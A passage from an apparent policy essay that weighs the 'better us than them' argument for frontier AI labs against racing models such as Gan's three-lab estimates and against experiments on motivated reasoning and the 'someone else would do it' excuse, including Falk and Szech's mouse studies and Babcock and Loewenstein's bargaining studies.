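In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study a rival that carries on whatever anyone else does. In their model, a firm can only continue or stop for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. The race always ends at a limited level of technology if the risk eventually outweighs the gain from further progress, each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational.

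They then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. The outcome depends on how much trust remains:

- When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster with certainty.
- When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race to ruin.
- When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

This partly supports the replacement argument. A firm that is sure enough that its rival is reckless is right to keep going, in the sense that stopping would cost it profits without ending the danger. But continuing doesn't make the world safer, and only earns the firm more profit before the disaster. In the low-trust case, two firms that would both have been willing to stop can destroy themselves because each wrongly suspects the other.

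In the invented game, if B has to choose before it knows what A will do, going slowly is its better choice unless it thinks A is more than about 86% likely to rush. Other payoffs would give a different threshold, but a firm would still need to estimate how likely its rivals are to rush rather than rely on a general sense that they are reckless.

When firms can detect more quickly that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops first can get its rival to stop sooner, but each firm is also more tempted to wait for the other to stop first. If detection is slow enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium even when each firm knows the other is rational.

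### Estimates for three labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between restraint by one lab and a rule that applies to all labs. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

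| What the labs do | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab nearly stops, rivals respond | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for rivals | 69 months for that lab, about 20 for rivals | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

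The labs race because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates and improves its chance at a commercial prize by arriving early. As a result, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least 0.083, whereas a cut of 0.0025 would be enough for the three labs acting together.

One lab's restraint reduces the risk by only 27% as much as the same limit would if it bound everyone. Companies can fairly cite that figure in favour of a universal rule. But the restraint still cuts the risk by 18 percentage points, a large benefit for an act that is useless or harmful according to the replacement argument. Most of that reduction does not depend on how rivals respond. By the model's formula, the risk would drop to about 61% even if they kept racing at full speed, because the restrained lab adds almost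 no danger of its own.

In this model, a lab that slows down alone finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to roughly 1%. Under the same assumptions, a lab that refuses to slow down alone is protecting its commercial position, and it is mistaken if it says it is protecting the world.

In Gan's model, rivals do not always slow down when one lab does. If one of three labs slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps by surviving without it. With five labs, the threshold is fifteen times. Below these thresholds the others speed up, so the result that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found does not always hold. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a different reason for rivals to hold back. A firm may delay entering a market to learn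 from the risks its competitors take, although a first-mover advantage can also lead firms to deploy too early.

In Gan's figures, the risk also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Starting a third lab that is just as careful as the other two therefore adds 22 percentage points of risk.

Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in the model would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing faster. If the labs also had a common limit on capability research, the risk would be about 4%.

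All these figures depend on assumptions nobody can check yet. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative. When he starts from a 25% risk instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and then sets the strength of competition to produce that share, so the model is not evidence that real labs race this hard.

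Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether voluntary pacing can last. Gan thinks a pledge to go slowly would collapse because each lab would gain by speeding up again. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it, so the labs cannot punish one that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can start racing again if they detect cheating, and that threat can hold an agreement together.

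### Carefulness is missing

None of these models tests premise 3, that the rival is less careful:

| Model | How the developers differ |
|---|---|
| *Racing to the Precipice* | In skill. They choose their safety level but have the same aims |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | In safety only through how they divide their resources |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | At most in starting capability |
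| *Racing to Ruin* | One may be a type that never stops, but it is no more dangerous while it races |
| Gan | They do not differ |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) | In capability. Any country that races gets the same safety level, 0.85 out of 1 |

If every lab is equally careful, the world loses nothing when one overtakes another. The models therefore can't show that the replacement argument is wrong when one lab really is safer. They do show that fast, dangerous races can arise without any reckless developer, so a race is no evidence that somebody in it is careless.

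How careful a company is may also depend on its position in the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind in a laboratory race tended more strongly towards unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a careful leader that lets a rival pass might become less careful, while the rival might become more careful.

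The models also mostly leave out premise 5, a leading company's influence on others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closest to including it, finding that a government project that puts safety ahead of speed can make private competitors more cautious. Anthropic makes a similar claim for itself, but it has to earn revenue and stay at the frontier, which a public project might not have to do.

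Suppose that A is more careful than B in the invented game, so that when both firms rush, A's AI carries a 20% risk and B's carries 40%. Each wins half the time, so the overall risk is 30%. If A goes slowly and B keeps rushing, the replacement argument is correct, because B now wins 90% of the time and the risk rises to 37%. But if B also slows down, the risk falls to 10%. A's restraint therefore lowers the expected risk if there is more than about a 26% chance that B will follow. To justify racing, a company in A's position needs to be more careful than its rival and also have good reason to think that the rival would not slow down.

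## Experiments on how interests shape sincere beliefs

The people who estimate how a lab's rivals would behave often own shares in the lab and have spent years defending it. Psychologists and economists have studied simpler versions of this situation by giving people a side to favour and then measuring what they believe.

### A case that would convince an outsider

Most later researchers start from the account in Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Even people with a strong directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed.

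Bias enters when people search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want. They don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. A student who hopes to do well, for example, may remember more past successes than failures and still feel objective. An executive who reasoned this way about the "better us than them" argument could support it with real arguments and defend them to a critic.

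People also judge evidence more harshly when they dislike its conclusion. Kunda describes a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one concluding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each group found more fault with the study it disagreed with, raising respectable objections such as small samples and missing controls. After reading both studies, the groups disagreed more than before.

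People who already believe something have a reason to doubt a study that contradicts it, so wishes may not be the cause here. Kunda tried to rule out this explanation by having men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it called the risks serious. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably started with similar beliefs about caffeine. The women who consumed a lot therefore seem to have been less convinced because they had something to lose if the article was true.

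The effect has limits. In a similar experiment, readers with a reason to reject a study still rated its strong points above its weak ones, but rated all of them lower than other readers did. In their review *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (December 2025), Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller add that people rarely keep a flattering belief that experience would quickly refute. Motivated reasoning seems most common when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for the replacement argument.

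According to Kunda's review, people who act against their own attitudes tend to rationalize by changing those attitudes afterwards only if they acted freely and could foresee bad consequences. The change spares them from concluding that they were foolish. Someone who founds an AI lab while warning that AI could be catastrophic meets both conditions. But the effect disappears when people have an unrelated way to reassure themselves that they aren't fools, so it is not inevitable.

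### One case file, two predictions

People choose which company to work for, so a correlation between their jobs and their beliefs doesn't show which influenced the other. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning interests at random. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues did this in repeated experiments based on one lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision.

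Two participants read the same 27 pages of case materials, one as the plaintiff and one as the defendant. Each predicts what a real judge awarded and earns a bonus for a close guess. They then have 30 minutes to settle, and both pay legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they don't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applies. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) recall in *Creating Convergence* that plaintiffs in the early experiments predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did.

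A 1995 version, which the same three ran with Colin Camerer, varied when people learned their role. Autor (2006) explains the design in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. One group learned their roles before reading the file, and the other learned them after reading it and making their predictions. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change a fair estimate they had already made. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

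This suggests that someone who studies the replacement argument before applying to a lab will judge it more fairly than someone who first studies it as an employee.

A replication weakens that evidence somewhat, though it seems to cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis that included the new data put most of the weight on no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, partly because they could trace the lower settlement rate to how participants weighed the legal arguments in their own favour.

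*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found a large effect with a bigger sample. Spamann had 391 students at two leading American law schools hold mock Supreme Court arguments about a real insider-trading case. In each group of three, one student represented the government, one represented the defendant and one played a justice. The students then predicted anonymously who would win.

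| Role | Share predicting that the government would win |
|---|---|
| Government's lawyer | 50% |
| Justice | 40% |
| Defendant's lawyer | 20% |

Most of the students had learned their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. They had no client, fee or prior commitment to either side. One class learned its roles five days ahead and showed a gap of about the same size. Spamann also reminded some students that he now wanted their opinions as neutral observers. The reminder made no detectable difference, although his sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

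As Spamann points out, a gap of 30 percentage points is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias. No one can tell from an average effect of this size whether a particular lawyer or chief executive is biased.

### What people believe in private

A negotiator might exaggerate in public but keep an honest estimate in private. If AI companies did the same with the "better us than them" argument, it would be a pretext. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments on whether people can keep their private estimates separate from their public claims.

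One experiment began with 139 professional auditors at one of the four biggest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The auditors had reason to guard against bias, because the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. However, the cases were hypothetical, and the difference of eight percentage points was modest.

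In the next experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone had the same information about a company for sale. The agents first gave a public opinion of its value. Each then wrote a private estimate that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value chosen by a panel of professors. An agent who had knowingly exaggerated in public therefore had a financial reason to give an honest figure in private.

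Across this experiment and a third one, the private judgments were biased in the same direction as the public ones. Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their own biased assessments. A $3 bonus is a weak incentive, but participants also had little reason to lie to the experimenter. AI executives' private emails could likewise match their public statements and still reflect a bias.

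Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) called the process "moral seduction" in an earlier paper on the same profession, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They argued that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

Arguing for a position can shift people's beliefs even when they argue for sport. Organisers of international debating competitions assign each team a side at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) surveyed debaters at these events and found that their beliefs about relevant facts moved towards their assigned side and that they became more confident in its case. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

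To investigate why people deceive themselves, Schwardmann and van der Weele had earlier run two experiments, reported in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), in which 688 participants took a difficult test. The researchers told half the participants that they could earn money by convincing someone face to face that they had done well. Before trying to convince anyone, these participants were already more overconfident than the others in their private estimates of their scores. The researchers also raised some participants' confidence at random by giving them imperfect feedback about their results, and those participants were then more persuasive.

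The head of an AI lab regularly has to convince investors, recruits and legislators that the lab is the careful one. These results suggest that the need to persuade could by itself make the leader more confident that this is true. That confidence would also make the leader more convincing, so an audience that treats visible confidence as a sign of good judgment could be misled.

Carnegie Mellon University describes research that deals more directly with how people judge rules for their own field. Loewenstein became interested in the question when he heard objections to a hospital's conflict-of-interest policy and wondered how they would sound if they were about a different field. His team found that physicians showed motivated bias when judging such policies for their own profession, and that financial planners showed a stronger pattern of the same kind. Policymakers could try a similar test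 by asking AI companies' staff to judge a licensing rule for drug makers before showing them the same rule for AI.

### How denial spreads in a company

These experiments involve individuals or pairs, but thousands of people work at a large lab and influence one another. The economist Roland Bénabou models this kind of influence in *Groupthink* (2013). People in his model feel pleasure or dread when they think about their future, which gives them a reason to ignore bad news, but ignoring it leads them to make worse decisions. Each person weighs the comfort of ignoring bad news against the harm from worse decisions, and which is greater depends on what everyone else does.

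In an example with invented numbers, an employee and ten colleagues learn that their project will probably fail. The employee loses 1 unit for each colleague who ignores the warning and continues. If the employee accepts the warning, dreading those losses feels half as bad as the losses themselves. If the employee ignores the warning too, the dread goes away, but the employee loses another 2 units through their own mistakes.

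| Colleagues who ignore the warning | Dread from facing the facts | Cost of ignoring them | Employee's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | Face the facts |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | Ignore them |

In Bénabou's model, denial is contagious when it harms other people, because one person's mistakes make the truth more painful for the rest. The same group could therefore settle into realism or denial, and nobody would want to be the exception. When denial helps other people, it gives them less reason to join in. If a sales team's groundless optimism makes everyone work harder for a shared bonus, the optimists improve their colleagues' prospects, so a colleague who faces the facts has less to dread.

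A leader's mistakes usually harm subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes harm the leader, so both realism and denial tend to spread from leaders to subordinates. Bénabou also finds that, before any bad news arrives, members of an organisation may want to protect people who would report it, but then want to silence them once it arrives.

This model fits frontier developers only in part. Their leaders talk about catastrophe in public, so they are hardly in denial about the danger, but they might ignore signs that their own company is making the race worse. Employees of a failing business can limit their losses by leaving, but quitting a lab doesn't protect anyone from a global catastrophe. By Bénabou's logic, recklessness at one lab could make the truth harder to face at another. This is a theoretical possibility, and the model is not evidence that any lab is in such a state.

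### Explanations that need no motive

People often already believe what they want to be true, so the influence of desires is hard to separate from that of prior beliefs. Hutmacher and colleagues treat this as one of the field's main unsolved problems. The problem is serious for AI labs, where many people took their jobs because they already accepted the replacement argument.

Uneven standards of proof can be rational under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a report concludes that rival labs would slow down if one lab did. Two readers initially give the report a 50% chance of being sound, in which case its conclusion is right. If it is unsound, its conclusion is no better than a coin toss. The readers differ only in how likely they initially think the rivals are to slow down.

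| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that rivals would carry on, before reading | 90% | 10% |
| Belief that the report is sound, after reading | 17% | 64% |
| Belief that rivals would carry on, after reading | 75% | 4% |

The first reader expects a sound report with this conclusion 5% of the time (half of 10%) and an unsound one 25% of the time, so the chance that this report is sound is 5 in 30, or 17%. This reader has only followed the formula, but looks like a partisan who dismisses unwelcome research.

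This defence works only if the starting beliefs are reasonable. Hutmacher and colleagues note that people choose which sources to trust, so their earlier evidence may not be neutral. A lab employee who puts the chance that rivals would carry on at 90% after years of hearing mostly from colleagues can update perfectly and still be badly wrong. The report also lowers the Bayesian reader's estimate from 90% to 75%, so in this example a reader who became *more* certain would be making a mistake.

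Some researchers think people should judge a study's methods without regard to its conclusion. Hutmacher and colleagues argue that experiments cannot settle whether this standard is right, because that is a question about how people ought to reason.

Experiments can, however, try to measure wishes and beliefs separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of a fictitious study, some without knowing its results. Both their beliefs and their wishes biased the ratings. Asking separate questions doesn't fully separate the two influences, because someone may believe that a policy works because they want it to.

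Random assignment rules out prior beliefs as the cause of the bias, but it doesn't rule out every explanation other than motive. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" because other researchers found that the bias lasts after people give up the role and no longer have any reason to favour their side. They may have spent so long assembling one side's story that it now seems the most coherent. A lab's policy staff could come to believe the replacement argument in this way without wanting it to be true. Legislators would still have reason to discount the staff's confidence, but it would be unfair to accuse the staff of believing the argument because it benefits them.

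Hutmacher and colleagues report that researchers have reproduced the basic finding many times with different topics, methods and measures, though the team would like more systematic replications of the core experiments. The part of Kunda's account with the clearest support is that people evaluate new information in a biased way. People also remember congenial facts better than uncongenial ones, but the difference is small on average and varies a lot between studies. Researchers disagree about whether skilled reasoners are less prone to bias or just better at defending what they already think.

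### AI developers and their critics

None of these experiments tested AI executives. The participants were mostly students, with some accountants, debaters and members of the public, and most had little money at stake and less than a day to think. The head of a lab may have billions of dollars at stake and years of experience. Higher stakes give a leader more reason both to get the answer right and to want a particular answer.

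Experience might do little to correct self-serving bias. Babcock and colleagues argue that litigants could learn about their bias only by going to trial repeatedly and doing worse than they expected, and even then they might blame the judge. The head of an AI lab gets less feedback than a litigant, because there will never be a verdict on whether the company made the world safer.

People who write about AI developers have mentioned these problems but not tested them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that competitive pressure may make developers less cautious, which makes a loss of control over AI more likely. They add that some people might deploy dangerous systems because they underestimate the risk, while others might calculate that it is worth taking.

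A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for some purpose. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) refer to the "inevitable blindspots" of developers who assess their own systems, and recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. There is no accepted standard for how much evidence is enough, so developers have to decide for themselves.

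A calculation by Barrett and colleagues shows how much a slight bias could matter. They examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in that part, a developer had to be about 99.3% confident in each component. If the right figure for each were 97%, the overall confidence would be only 81%. A developer who was just over two percentage points too optimistic about each component would therefore estimate the chance of error at one in twenty when it was about one in five. They caution that their method assumes the components are independent, and that other kinds of argument might do better.

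The bargaining experiments suggest an easy way to reduce the bias. Babcock and colleagues gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked the students in 23 of the 49 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. One of those 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was about $4,700 in the pairs that listed weaknesses and $21,800 in the others. The study was small, and participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted. An AI company could still try this by having its leaders write down the best evidence that the company has made the race more dangerous.

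Kunda reports that people judged more carefully when they expected to justify their conclusions to others, but only if they learned this before seeing the evidence. An outside review of a lab's safety claims may therefore do more good if the lab commits to it before testing begins.

In earlier research, Babcock and Loewenstein warned negotiators about the bias, but this didn't change their predictions or how often they settled. The negotiators expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

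Critics of AI companies could easily make the same mistake. Some people who campaign for a slowdown have built careers on the danger of AI or depend on donors who fear it, and others have made public predictions they would not want to retract. They may be as quick to dismiss evidence of AI's benefits as a lab is to dismiss evidence of its risks. Nothing in Kunda's account suggests that they are less prone to this than executives, though their motives don't refute their arguments.

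The two sides may not be equally biased. Few campaigners stand to gain as much money as a lab's founders do, though Spamann's students became biased without being offered any. The two sides also differ in how easily they can act on a mistaken belief. Without a binding rule, a lab that underestimates the risk can go ahead and build, so the least worried developer may set the pace for everyone. Campaigners who overestimate the risk have to persuade a government before they can slow anyone down. If they succeed, though, their mistake would also affect everyone, including patients waiting for treatments that AI might have helped to find.

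## Experiments on the excuse that someone else would do it, and on racing

Economists have tested the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" by offering people money to cause harm and varying whether somebody else could cause the same harm if they refused. Experiments that assign people a side in a lawsuit show how interests bias beliefs, but they don't test this excuse.

### Mice and markets

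The best-known of these studies is *Morals and Markets* (2013), by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech. They offered people in Bonn a choice between money and the life of a healthy laboratory mouse. Some decided alone whether to take €10 and have the mouse gassed. Others bargained in a market, where the mouse died if a buyer and a seller agreed on a price. Of those who decided alone, 45.9% let the mouse die for €10, compared with 75.9% in a market. Prices fell sharply when many buyers and sellers competed.

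In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk said traders can tell themselves that someone else will buy or sell if they don't. When the goods had no moral significance, people made similar choices alone and in markets. Szech said this was because they had no guilt to share or excuse.

But the market differed from the solitary choice in other ways too. Traders had a partner in the deal and decided repeatedly, while people on their own decided once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir found that the gap disappeared when people in both settings decided repeatedly. The falling prices are also weak evidence, since competition between sellers can lower a price without changing anyone's morals.

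### Groups of eight

Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested replaceability without a market. They had 124 people each decide alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed. Another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Everyone chose at the same time, and anyone who chose the money got €10, but if even one person did, all eight mice were killed.

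Of the participants who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every group contained at least one person who took it, so all the mice in the group condition died. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) report the same main result in the published version.

A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7% of people kept €10 instead of donating €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's €120 donation, 58.3% kept the money. When the groups learned what had happened and chose again, that share rose by 12.5 percentage points, compared with less than one point among people deciding alone.

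### A correct calculation or an excuse

Being in a group reduces the difference that one person's choice makes. In Falk and Szech's model, a person takes the money if it is worth more to them than the moral weight they give the harm, multiplied by the chance that their choice decides the outcome. Suppose someone values €10 at 10 units and gives killing a mouse a weight of 15. Alone, they refuse. In a group of eight, their choice decides the outcome only if the other seven all refuse. Killing eight mice has a weight of 120, so they should refuse only if the chance of that is more than 8.3%. Since only 41% of group members refused, the chance was about 0.2%, and this person can take the money without deceiving themselves.

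People could also use the belief that someone else would do it as an excuse for an act they would otherwise refuse, even when their own choice determines the outcome. Economists call this the replacement excuse. To detect it, experimenters must offer people the excuse without changing the consequences of their choice.

Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, came close to testing this excuse with 2,369 people in Germany. They asked participants, among other things, whether they would travel from Munich to Paris by plane or by train. The trip was imaginary, but the researchers carried out one choice for a random fifth of the participants. Choosing the flight earned €25, and choosing the train paid for a 156 kg cut in carbon emissions. Nobody else could claim the money or cancel the cut, so no participant was actually replaceable.

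Some participants read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take their seat. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight than people who had read nothing. The same excuse had a similar but less certain effect on a choice between T-shirts, and no clear effect on a choice between apples.

Another group read only neutral facts, such as that tickets were still available and that other people faced the same decision. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports that, in the later analysis, the replacement excuse had no significant effect beyond that of the facts, while the excuse that an empty seat might go to waste did. So there is good evidence that people behave more selfishly when they really are replaceable, but much weaker evidence that the thought of being replaceable is enough to make them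 feel that doing so is acceptable.

AI companies usually make a stronger claim, that whoever replaced them would be worse. Falk and Szech quote a similar defence of British arms sales to Saudi Arabia. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, told Parliament that other Western countries would supply the weapons with "nothing like the same compunctions." Falk and Szech suspect that this further claim is often just an excuse, because their participants did more harm in groups without needing it. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but every replacement in their experiments was exactly as harmful as the person replaced, so the results can't show whether Johnson was right about other arms exporters or whether a lab is right about its rivals.

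### Whether people exaggerate their replaceability

If people distort their beliefs to excuse themselves, group members should underestimate the chance that their own choice matters. Falk and Szech asked them to estimate this chance, and those who gave low estimates were much more likely to take the money. Of the 17 people in the mouse experiment who thought nobody else in their group would choose to kill, only one chose to kill. Participants may have sincerely based their choices on their estimates, or they may have made up the estimates afterwards to justify taking €10.

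To test whether the participants' beliefs were excuses, the researchers described the charity experiment to 87 observers, who had nothing to excuse, and paid them for accurately estimating the chance that one person's choice would decide the outcome. The observers' estimates were about the same as the participants', and both groups greatly overestimated that chance. The participants' error therefore made taking the money harder to excuse, and with accurate beliefs more of them would probably have taken it.

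Other experiments give some support to the opposite view. Danzer and Holzmann's participants guessed that 53% of the others would choose the flight, but 35% did. Reading the replacement excuse raised the guess by a further 3.7 percentage points. But the researchers did not pay for accurate guesses, and participants may have taken the excuse as a hint about what other people do.

In *Well Excuse Me!*, Ahumada, Chen and colleagues repeated a 2015 experiment by Rafael Di Tella and colleagues. The experiment tested whether people who stand to gain at someone else's expense convince themselves that the other person is selfish. The replication found distorted beliefs about the participant's own partner, though the effect was weaker than in the original, and found no distortion in beliefs about people in general.

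The replacement argument depends on beliefs about a few particular rivals, so the finding about partners is probably more relevant. An executive may judge fairly whether *somebody* would build the technology and still be too ready to think badly of a specific competitor.

### Norms that limit the excuse

Some people refuse even when they are sure that refusing will achieve nothing. In the mouse experiment, about 18% of the group members who saw no chance of affecting the outcome still turned down the €10. They acted as Bernard Williams thought George the chemist might.

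Whether people use this excuse may depend on what others think of the act. *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic* (Bartling, 2015) described a large experiment on selfish acts that another participant could carry out instead. When a clear social norm condemned the act, whether someone else could do it made no difference, and people seemed to consider only their own conduct. Without a clear norm, they seemed to consider the outcome and were more willing to act selfishly if someone else could do it.

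Bartling and Özdemir became more cautious about this result over time. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), they reported a clear pattern in which people did not use the excuse if a norm condemned the act. In the published version (2023), they wrote only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. Holzmann also describes a 2024 market experiment by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman in which people agreed that a norm condemned the behaviour but did it anyway.

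There is no settled norm against building frontier AI. Many people admire those who do it, and others think it reckless. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the excuse that someone else will do it has the most influence in these conditions. A widely accepted limit on what anyone should train might weaken the excuse even before a government enforced it.

### Replaceable people and common rules

Someone whose own restraint achieves nothing has a strong reason to want a rule that binds everybody. Holzmann tested whether people see it that way. Participants could buy up to two products, each of which earned them money but caused carbon emissions. Some were the only buyer in their market, while others shared it with a second buyer, who could take whatever the first one left. Participants then voted on a carbon price that would apply to everyone in their market.

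Support for the price was about five points *lower* in the shared market when the revenue went to the state budget, but sharing the market did not significantly change support when the revenue went back to participants or into environmental projects. Holzmann suggests people may have thought it unfair to price other buyers out.

A carbon price for shoppers is very different from a safety rule for AI labs, and the effect appeared under only one of three uses of the revenue. The result still complicates the test of whether a company accepts a universal rule, because people who know they are replaceable can oppose such a rule for reasons unrelated to a hidden wish to carry on.

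### A race for two pounds

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied competition more directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online to play rival companies, and their main analysis covers 338 players. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

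The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for a player who chose Unsafe half the time. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each in every group.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Points each player could expect if both always chose Unsafe |
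|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 61.2 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 27.2 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 6.8 |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither of these main predictions. The 10% group, which they added later, did choose Unsafe more often. But the level of risk may not explain the difference, because the groups played at different times and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

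The rules partly explain why people took such large risks. The smallest lead wins the whole prize, so even a cautious player has reason to choose Unsafe once. Against a rival who plays Safe for nine rounds, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win, and even in the 90% group it carries only a 10% risk of a setback. A player who does this can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from staying Safe throughout.

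After the registered predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. In the clearest one, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The effect named in the paper's title has less support. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern seemed to reverse, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these patterns establishes a cause.

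So the experiment gives only slight support to the idea that a lab becomes reckless when it falls behind, and more to the idea that labs copy one another. If they do, a lab that cuts corners makes its rivals less careful, and one that holds back might make them more careful, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

The experiment did not test the replacement excuse, because an Unsafe choice risked only the player's own earnings. A player who lost the race faced no setback, unlike the losers of a real race that ended in catastrophe.

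### From strangers to executives

In the experiments, people with only €10 at stake, and no career or shares to protect, did more harm when they were replaceable. Lab leaders who reason the same way need not be unusually greedy or callous. But the experiments can't show how strongly such reasoning affects a particular executive, who would have a far greater harm to excuse.

The players in the racing experiment were strangers who could not talk, sign an agreement or invite an inspector. Executives can do all three, which should make mutual restraint easier for them. But they also have histories with one another. Musk and Altman, for example, have opposed each other in court and may trust each other less than two anonymous players would.

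Participants in the mouse experiment chose anonymously and collected their money in sealed envelopes, whereas rivals can often see when a leading lab holds back. Falk and Szech ran a version of the charity experiment closer to the labs' situation, in which 30 groups of eight chose one after another and each person saw the earlier choices. Of those who went first, 43.3% kept the money, about the same share as among people deciding alone, although they thought there was only a 31% chance that everyone after them would donate. Among everyone who had seen no selfish choice before their own turn, 32.2% kept the money. Once somebody had kept it, 94.8% of those who followed did too. Visible restraint seems to have encouraged more restraint, but one selfish choice was enough to cancel a group's donation, and only two of the 30 donations survived.

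## How AI leaders publicly explain their need to stay at the frontier

In public, AI leaders usually give other reasons for building AI besides the argument that someone else would. They say that safety research needs the strongest models, that a leading company sets norms for the others, that governments listen to it, and that AI will bring enormous benefits. Some of these reasons require a company to be first or near the front, but others may require only access to a strong model that somebody else built.

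### Sam Altman

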